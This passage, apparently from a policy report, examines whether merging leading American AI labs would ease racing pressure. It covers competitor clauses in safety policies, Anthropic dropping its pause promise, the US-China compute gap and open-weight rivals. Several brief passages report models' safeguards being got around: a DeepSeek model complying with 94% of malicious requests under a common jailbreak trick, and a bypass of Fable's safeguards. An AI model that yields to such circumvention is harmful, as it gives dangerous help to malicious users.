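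Frontier labs publish safety policies that describe the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards each one requires. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of 13 such policies explicitly or implicitly took competitors' models into account. A company whose policy does this could weaken its own safeguards after a competitor released a similar model with weaker ones. The table gives the conditions in three policies.

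| Policy | What another developer has to do | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Pass a capability threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so pose a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Develop or release a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards | Rigorously confirm this, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer |
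| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Make a model with similar capabilities publicly available under weaker security | Reconsider whether its recommended level of security is still worthwhile |

The other three companies are less explicit. Meta treats a model as critically dangerous only if a threat would not occur without that particular model. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download, and Amazon similarly compares a model with public research and tools.

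None of these clauses names a country. OpenAI's applies to "another frontier AI model developer", which could be Google or DeepSeek. Anthropic's promise to press the US government for regulation suggests that it had in mind an American company the government could regulate, though it could also have asked for action against a foreign one. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer whose weaker safeguards posed a serious risk.

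An American rival is more likely to trigger such a clause first, because American labs usually reach new capabilities first. But OpenAI might find it easier to confirm that a Chinese model lacks safeguards, because anyone can download and test many Chinese models, while American companies keep much of their safety work private.

The companies argue that strict safeguards achieve little once a similar model is available without them. Williams and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. A company has to judge a competitor's capabilities and safeguards correctly, yet Anthropic was not certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a capability threshold. Competitive pressure could also bias the judgment toward the answer that lets the company spend less. Even if the company judges correctly, weakening its own safeguards may increase risk, because accidents become more likely as more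 people use poorly protected models.

Small concessions could also add up across the industry. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the other developer, but this still lets it lower its safeguards almost to that developer's level. A third company could then compare itself with OpenAI and weaken its own safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism soon after OpenAI published it.

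OpenAI still applied the framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first model with Critical cybersecurity capability. It had already begun rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), so the clause may not last in this form. The same article reports that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. That is a large amount for a company so short of computing power that, as Siddiqui reports, it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. OpenAI was evidently willing to give up substantial computing power for safety after a serious incident, whether or not its rivals did the same.

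A merged program that inherited such a clause could still use it. Only a developer outside the program could then trigger it, and a Chinese model with weak safeguards would meet the condition just as an American one does now. This is one way the pressure to race could shift to the contest with China. Congress or the program's director could prevent this by removing the clause.

### Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause

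Anthropic's original policy committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if its safeguards could not keep up. Anthropic removed the commitment on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic changed its policy in large part because of what it expected competitors to do. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, the company argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would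 set the pace. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

Another reason Anthropic gave was that it had found it difficult to tell whether a model had passed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. Some of the strictest safeguards also seemed impossible for one company to put in place. RAND had described security against the most capable government hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. This security obstacle would remain if Anthropic had no competitors, although a state-led program might overcome it more easily than a company.

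Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the change was smaller than it looked. The old policy's clause about competitors had always made the promise conditional, and Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. But Anthropic used to promise strong future safeguards unless competitors failed to match them, and now it promises weaker ones unless competitors adopt strong ones or Anthropic has a clear lead. Williams and Freund prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

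Three commitments in the current policy depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, leading research teams.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
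- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will match or exceed their safeguards and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but does not promise to.

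The first commitment, under which Anthropic would use up its lead, shows what a merger might change. With several American labs close together, Anthropic can rarely be sure that no competitor will soon catch up. If those labs merged, the nearest competitor would be Chinese and a few months behind, and the merged program would have to decide whether a few months counts as "soon". The second commitment would depend entirely on outsiders, and a single careless Chinese developer with a highly capable model could release the program from it.

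In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers cited the February decision. Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark signed the statement, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). It had more than 1,000 signatures by November 24, according to the group's newsletter.

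Amodei replied to this kind of criticism at the end of the month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The essay also outlines legislation to slow frontier AI development. Both sides agree that Anthropic is in a race, but they disagree about whether a careful company makes the race safer by taking part or only adds another competitor. The February decision supports the critics to some extent, because Anthropic gave up a burdensome promise that rivals had not matched.

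### Twenty days without Anthropic's best models

In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market three days after their launch (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The shutdown could have shown how rivals respond when a leading lab has to stop.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. Under export control rules, it required Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

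The government's letter did not detail its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor software flaws that were already known. It argued that other public models could find them too, and *US government forces Anthropic to pull its advanced AI models* (Siddiqui, 2026) names OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as one such model. The Commerce Department later lifted the controls without explaining them (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*), and users got the models back on July 1 (Moon, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*).

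It is unclear whether American or Chinese rivals sped up in those weeks. Parekh writes that the government went on to restrict access to OpenAI's models too, so Anthropic's main rival could not take full advantage. Three weeks is also too short to plan and train a frontier model. A rival could have released a nearly finished model early or won over some of Anthropic's customers, but a decision to train faster would have shown up only months later. OpenAI's launch of Astra in September is equally consistent with such a decision and with an unchanged schedule.

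The episode is better evidence about the government's power. Officials stopped the sale of a frontier model within hours, without merging any companies or using the Defense Production Act. But they did not stop Anthropic from training its next model, and an order against one company gives an advantage to competitors that have the same flaw. A rule covering every American lab would avoid this problem at home but would give Chinese developers the same advantage.

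### How competition can raise standards

Competition can also make companies more careful, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top." When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

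He thinks the effect is strongest when the leading company sets the example, but admits that a company in the lead also speeds up the field and that commercial competition can drive standards down. Williams and colleagues add that a good safety record can attract customers and staff, prepare a company for regulation and protect its reputation after an incident.

The spread of safety policies supports him. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed 12 companies with such policies. Anthropic also says that some companies introduced biological-weapons filters similar to its own, and that the policies influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union.

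But governments were pushing in the same direction. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies before the next summit, in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first ones that month, which suggests the deadline mattered at least as much as recruiting did. Amodei's evidence is his account of conversations with people he hired, and he does not name a practice that spread because of recruiting.

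Weaker rules may have spread too. Anthropic widened its clause about competitors in October 2024. In February 2025, Google DeepMind first made its safeguards depend on what other developers did, and OpenAI did the same in April. They may not have copied Anthropic, since all three companies faced the same problem. Google DeepMind (2025) argued that one developer's security measures lose much of their social value if others do not adopt them. But if the spread of safety policies is evidence that companies adopt their competitors' practices, so is the spread of these exceptions.

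Whether a safety practice spreads probably depends on how far it sets a company back. A company loses little ground by publishing a policy or filtering some dangerous questions, but it could lose a lot by pausing for a long time. Anthropic withdrew its promise to make a long pause instead of persuading others to match it. Its current commitment to copy better safeguards applies only when copying them is no more expensive for Anthropic than for the competitor that uses them.

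A merger would end useful as well as harmful competition among American labs. Researchers who disliked the merged program's safety practices could no longer move to a more careful American frontier lab, and the program's director would have no domestic rival to shame into improving. The loss would be small if most good practices come from regulation, but large if Amodei is right that labs adopt them to compete for recruits.

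### Data that could separate domestic from foreign pressure

The most useful data would be dated records of how long each lab planned to test a model and how long it actually did. Researchers could compare how much labs shortened testing after American and Chinese releases. Suppose a lab that plans 60 days of testing cuts this to 45 after an American rival releases a model, but only to 58 after a Chinese developer does. That would suggest domestic pressure is much stronger. The comparison would have to use rival models of similar capability, because a lab may react more to stronger models, and most of those are American.

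Labs could also record which competitor wins each lost customer or job candidate. Amodei already asks recruits to tell the companies they turn down why they did so, so those companies may have some of this information.

Researchers could also study events that affect only one group of rivals. If tighter chip export controls set back Chinese developers and American labs then tested for longer, that would mean foreign pressure had been shortening their tests. To test for domestic pressure, researchers could check whether Google, Meta and SpaceXAI changed their schedules during OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's six-week delay, and whether Chinese developers did.

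Outsiders cannot see most of these records. Anthropic has begun to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and evaluators with such access at several labs could collect the same figures from each. Companies could also name the competitor whenever they cite competition as a reason to relax a safeguard. OpenAI has promised to announce such changes, but its promise does not clearly require it to name the competitor.

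## Evidence on the contest between the United States and China

If competition with China were the main reason American labs hurry, most of the pressure to race would remain after a merger. That would require China to be trying to reach AGI first, and to be close enough that waiting would be too risky for an American program. The evidence for both conditions is weaker than American officials and companies suggest. But the US government already makes policy as if the contest were close, and a merger would put that government in charge of the labs.

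### Whether China's government is racing to AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that American companies are racing each other to AGI while China's government is not. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods were probably not enough to reach it. China's leaders had not made AGI a national goal, it was unclear whether they wanted it, and there was no sign of a large state project to build it.

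According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, Beijing mainly wants AI to help the economy move away from low-cost exports. After Zhipu and DeepSeek released models in 2024 that matched Western ones, the government pushed harder to get businesses to use AI. A government trying to reach AGI first might have picked one of those companies as a national champion instead.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that American companies use talk of a race to argue against regulation and for access to copyrighted data. According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), many people who promote the idea also profit from it through their investments. These interests are a good reason to check their claims, but they do not make the claims false. The evidence against a race is also limited, because it comes from public policy, which would not reveal a secret program, and predates the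 most capable models of 2026.

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* gives a similar picture of Chinese companies, which have less money and fewer chips than their American rivals. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. Chinese companies therefore concentrate on getting more out of each chip, for example through quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely and can halve the memory it needs. They also compete to put AI into phones, cars and robots. China's latest five-year plan makes "embodied AI", which includes robots and self-driving vehicles, a target industry.

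Brookings attributes this approach partly to government policy and partly to the shortage of chips. The reason matters for a merger because Chinese companies may continue to avoid the race to AGI if their government prefers other goals, but could join as soon as they had enough chips if the shortage is their only reason for avoiding it.

The heads of at least two of the four main Chinese developers already want to build AGI. Brookings names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions to the general lack of interest in AGI. Liang said in a 2024 interview that AGI was DeepSeek's goal and that its problem was access to advanced chips, not money. Wu said in September 2025 that AGI would be only a step toward superintelligence. A merged American program would therefore have ambitious Chinese rivals even if Beijing never adopted their goal.

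### Whether a race would start if nobody wanted one

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define racing as developing AI mainly to reach AGI before others do. They conclude that no such race is under way. Governments had invested relatively little in cutting-edge AI, researchers still moved between labs and countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models. They argue that all of this would be unlikely in a real race.

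Some of these signs look weaker now. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper about competition with China, reports that Chinese labs seem to be keeping their best models to themselves. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters headline saying that China has told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States. Either change could have another explanation. For example, a company may stop giving its models away because it needs the money.

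Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also dispute the common assumption that racing is a state's better choice whatever the other side does. They argue that racing increases the risk of catastrophe and that the winner might not gain control over the loser. The table shows what one state gets in their revised version of the game.

| | Other state holds back | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 0 |
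| Races | 3 | 1 |

They put little weight on the exact numbers, but the order alone favors racing. In this table, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the other state races. A state that could not influence its rival would therefore race unless it was certain that the rival would hold back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case for restraint depends on one state's choice influencing the other's. If the other state is 80% likely to hold back when the first one does, but 20% likely when the first one races, holding back has an average payoff of 2.4 and racing 1.4. They also think that racing can persuade an opponent that it has to race too, which would make the belief in a race self-fulfilling. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise argues that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold, even if it is not racing now.

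By this reasoning, a merger announced as a way to beat China would count as racing, while one that came with a visible slowdown might not.

### How the rivalry affects American policy

Administrations of both parties have treated the contest as real. President Biden's senior officials judged every move by whether it would keep China from getting ahead in AI, according to an account of private conversations with them quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead because this was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

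The clearest evidence that rivalry with China creates pressure to race is a remark by President Trump. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that when Trump agreed with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to set up a system of AI alerts in September 2026, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

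The labs mostly watch each other when deciding how fast to move. A merger would end much of that rivalry, but it would also transfer decisions about pace to the government, which is mostly concerned with China. Competition with China could therefore become the main source of pressure to race, even if China did nothing new.

Export controls are another sign of rivalry. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent them in other countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centers anywhere in the world now need a license for advanced chips if they provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licenses for such chips in Indonesia, Malaysia,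 Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies. Many lawmakers still consider the controls too weak, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

But American policy has been inconsistent. The government lets China buy the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, under license. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes this as a sign that Washington has not fully committed to racing either. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

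China has not taken full advantage of the offer of H200 chips. Brookings reports that Beijing limited imports to favor its own chip industry, and Bessent said in November that Chinese orders had been few. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably have bought every chip it could. Beijing may instead be preparing for a long contest in which the United States could cut off supplies at any time. Chinese executives seem more impatient than their government. According to Anthropic, one told an interviewer that getting the restricted American chips would make a "huge, really huge" difference, and dismissed the worry that imports would delay self-sufficiency.

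### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In a May 2026 paper on competition with China, Anthropic says it is essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments. The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In the other, the US has failed to tighten its controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

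The company argues that a close contest would be bad for safety because labs in both countries would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also thinks China is more likely to cooperate on safety when the American lead is large.

Anthropic wants to lengthen the lead mainly by slowing China. It wants the US government to stop chip smuggling, close off foreign data centers and punish distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of using thousands of fake accounts to distill American models. If these measures can produce the same lead as pooling American chips, they would give safety researchers more time without a merger.

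The paper says much less about how the lead would make AI safer. In its good scenario, American labs still release much more powerful models in 2028 and the lead is still growing, so they have not given up any of it to slow down. The United States uses its "breathing room" to set rules for AI, but nothing in the scenario requires competing labs to slow down together.

Anthropic's assessment of its Chinese competitors calls for some caution because its recommendations would also hurt them. Anthropic does give evidence that Chinese labs take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In American government tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures show weak safeguards, but not that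 the labs neglected safety because of a rival.

Anthropic expects a continuing contest for advantage, and is wary of the word "race" because it implies that one side can win for good. That expectation fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's description of China better than the paper's tone suggests, since a government can compete hard over AI without trying to reach AGI first.

### How far behind Chinese developers are

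Estimates of the American lead in the best models range from a few months to most of a year. In May Anthropic put the lead at several months or more and called such estimates uncertain. In late November *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

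The gap in computing power is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI data centers for the research group Epoch AI. They identified the cooling equipment on its buildings from satellite images and used it to estimate how much power the computers inside could use. They then used the buildings' opening dates and estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably there.

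Three of the four main buildings at Huawei's Horinger data center were running. Cottier and Bye estimate that they hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these have the computing power of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the SpaceX data center in Tennessee, or roughly 3% to 12% when counting only the uncertainty in the Horinger estimate. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

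Comparing two sites reveals little about total computing power, because a country can have many smaller data centers, but estimates of chip production also favor the United States. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Memory is one bottleneck, but even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as it could get at home in 2028, Epoch AI estimates that its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

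These production figures leave out the American chips that Chinese companies use. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. The November rule should make this harder, but it is too recent to have had a measurable effect on models.

Rented and smuggled chips, distillation, and more efficient methods all help explain how Chinese developers with so little domestic computing power stay within months of the leaders. Brookings attributes only part of their success to distillation, because Chinese labs also publish real innovations.

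### What the size of the gap means for a merged program

A merged program that spent four extra months on testing would lose its lead if China were three months behind, but would still be five months ahead if China were nine months behind. Whether competition with China would dominate the program's decisions therefore depends on the size of its lead, which is uncertain by about six months.

A pause might also shorten the American lead by less than this calculation implies. Chinese labs that learn from American models would have less to learn from if American labs stopped releasing new ones. If the Chinese labs then advanced at half speed, a four-month pause would shorten the lead by only two months. They would not slow down this way if China stole unreleased models, or if they could do without American ones.

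The gap in computing power matters more for the future. AI systems are starting to do AI research, and more chips let them run more experiments. If such research becomes the main source of progress, a country with many times more computing power should pull ahead. American labs would then have more time to spare, whether or not they merged.

Colossus 2 belongs to a single company, so at least one American lab already has far more computing power at one site than Huawei has at Horinger. The United States does not need a merger to have more computing power than China. A merger would mainly help by letting the labs use the American lead without fearing each other. But a very wide gap is dangerous, because a government that expects to lose may turn to sabotage or force.

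### Signs of movement in late 2026

When China's leader, Xi Jinping, met Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, he publicly urged the two countries to address AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that a resolution Xi and other party leaders drafted in 2024 proposed an "AI security oversight system".

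Xi's remarks in Shenzhen are too general to show how worried he is. If China's leaders fear losing control of AI, they have a reason to hold back, as in the models where states pause once they think a catastrophe would be bad enough. They may also take very powerful AI more seriously than their advisers did in 2025. That could give them a reason to start a crash program if they came to think the United States would build superintelligence whatever China did.

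Chinese policy has also moved toward more control of the industry. The State Council has been working on a general AI law since 2023, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke. In November 2026, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to hold regular talks about AI's risks and benefits. American officials call the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence", while the Chinese version of the announcement says "AI" (ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*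 (2026).

In November, before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After the meeting, he said the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI.

None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. EconoTimes reports in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It also reports that Trump rejected global rules that might constrain AI while he was in Shenzhen.

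If an AI system from one country caused damage in the other, a quick explanation over a hotline might stop officials from treating an accident as an attack. A hotline would do less to reduce suspicion of a merged American program, since neither country has promised to report what it is building.

### How Beijing might answer an American merger

China's AI industry is at least as divided as America's. Its developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, ByteDance, Tencent, Huawei and MiniMax, and they compete hard for users. Brookings reports that ByteDance launched a phone with an assistant that can operate other companies' apps, while Huawei and Alibaba each built a different system to do the same. The new phones have struggled to get access to major apps such as Tencent's WeChat. This rivalry may lead Chinese labs to rush, as it does in the United States, but nobody seems to have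 measured its effect on their testing.

The Chinese state already has strong control over the country's AI companies without owning most of them. It can limit which foreign chips they buy, and since 2023 it has required companies to register many public AI services. In 2020, regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. Anthropic says the Chinese Communist Party controls all Chinese labs and reports that China's military uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

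Beijing's control over its companies makes a merger of Chinese labs easier but less necessary. Merging American labs would give the US government many new powers over them, while Beijing would gain fewer from a merger because it can already give its companies instructions that they are unlikely to refuse.

The best reason to expect China to centralize is its shortage of chips. If it divides a small supply among many labs, none may have enough for the largest training runs. Anthropic cites a study that expects the United States to have about 11 times China's computing power if it tightens its controls. If each country divided its computing power equally among five labs, each American lab would have 11 times as much as each Chinese lab. If only the American labs merged, their program would have 55 times as much as each Chinese lab. If China merged its labs too, the ratio would return to 11.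 China could therefore undo most of the relative gain from an American merger by copying it.

But China has had this reason to pool its chips for years and has not done so, and its main labs remain separate. It also had reasons to be alarmed. The United States imposed wide export controls, a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, and in 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview proved able to find and exploit software flaws on its own. One Chinese security analyst compared it to a Gatling gun facing people who were still sharpening swords. A merger would be a stronger signal than any of these events, though, because it would show that the US government had reorganized its leading technology industry around AI.

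China's economic goals also favor leaving the labs as they are. Factories, hospitals and phone makers probably benefit more from several companies competing to sell them cheap models than from one secret project. Putting China's best chips into such a project would leave fewer for those companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe a 2025 law that promised private companies stronger rights, and see it as part of a possible shift away from state-led innovation. They admit it was too early to know whether the reforms would succeed. A government that felt its survival was at stake could reverse them quickly.

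Beijing could also take a middle course by sending most of the available chips to one or two labs, buying more H200s while it still could, and leaving the companies legally independent. This seems more likely than a full merger because it would address the chip shortage without much disruption to the rest of the industry. It would also be harder for American officials to detect. They could misread ordinary support for a favored company as a crash program, or miss a real one, and they would have to set the pace of their own merged program based on their best guess.

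## Developers who would remain outside a merged program

A merger of the five leading American labs would leave out many developers besides China's best-known companies. Some release their AI models for free, some have the backing of rich governments, and some will be started later by people who now work for OpenAI or Google. In the contest models, developers that stay out of a merger can gain more from it than those that join. Whether these outsiders would make a merged program hurry depends on how close they are to it and how fast they can catch up.

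### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission. Chinese companies make most of the best ones, including Moonshot AI's Kimi, Zhipu's GLM and Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin reports in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that Qwen models have been downloaded more than 700 million times and that people have built over 180,000 other models from them.

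Estimates of how far these models trail the best closed ones depend on the test. The table draws on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), which reports results from Britain's AI Security Institute, and *How far behind are open models?*

| Source | Abilities tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
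| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Semafor, August 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, which may be why the lag is longer on private ones.

These figures also measure how long ago closed models reached the level that open models have now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares each open model with the earliest closed model that scored at least as well. In June 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index by Artificial Analysis and matched GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Fable 5 had already scored 60, and the 3.4-month gap does not show how long an open model would need to reach that score.

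Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that it rivaled the leading American models on key benchmarks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that British and American government testers found a larger gap in hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the scores suggest.

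### Other developers

Several American companies also fall outside the leading five. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters in July 2026. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia also develop their own models. Their AI work is smaller than the frontier labs', but each could afford a frontier training run. Other firms start from another developer's weights. Cursor, which sells programming tools, made its Composer 2 model by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Graylin.

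Europe's best-known developer is the French company Mistral. It trained its Large 3 model on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to *Mistral unveils next generation models for NVIDIA platforms*, whereas SpaceX's Colossus 2 has some 550,000 newer chips. LabIndex's *Mistral Medium 3.5* reports that the model, released in April 2026, scored 39 on the Artificial Analysis index, well below GLM-5.2 and Fable 5, although the index may have changed slightly between the tests. The European Union hopes to raise €200 billion for AI, part of which would fund four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each.

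The Gulf states have plenty of money but depend on American technology. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United Arab Emirates has put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, and that Saudi Arabia's state-backed HUMAIN plans to spend more than $100 billion. The Emirates also make the open-weight Falcon models. To get American chips, they had to accept export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no country except the United States and China is on a credible path to building frontier models independently.

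The hardest developers to assess are companies that researchers might found to avoid joining a merged program. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it became one of the leaders within a few years. But a new company would now need far more money. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The founders would have to raise sums like these while competing with the government for chips.

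### How an outsider catches up

A follower's first advantage is knowing that something can be done. When OpenAI released o1, the first model that reasoned at length before answering, several other labs built similar models within months. Some used several times less computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A small academic team with little public information to work from came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

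The follower then has to find out which published methods work and train a model with them. Even if it understood a new method on the day of its release, training might take another three months while the leader kept improving. The follower also needs computing power for experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more of it on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not spared them most of the computing that research requires.

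Published methods may also help the leader more than the follower. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of network. The older network needed about 8 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. A company with few chips therefore gained less from the new design than a company with many.

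A follower can save more through distillation, in which it trains its own model on the leading model's answers to many questions. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on a graduate-level science test. After training on R1's answers, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen scored 62%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 34%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. The leader can make distillation harder by no longer selling its best model, or by selling it only to customers it trusts. A merged program could do this more easily than a company that needs the revenue.

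Departing staff can bring unpublished knowledge to their new employers, such as which experiments failed. Researchers now move in both directions, and the leading labs pay much better. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A merged program would lose this advantage if it paid civil-service salaries, as Schneier and Sanders suggest.

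All these methods bring a follower closer to the leader but are unlikely to put it ahead. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyzed 809 models and found that computing power accounted for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Their data end in early 2025, before much of the recent progress in training models to reason, so the share may be different now.

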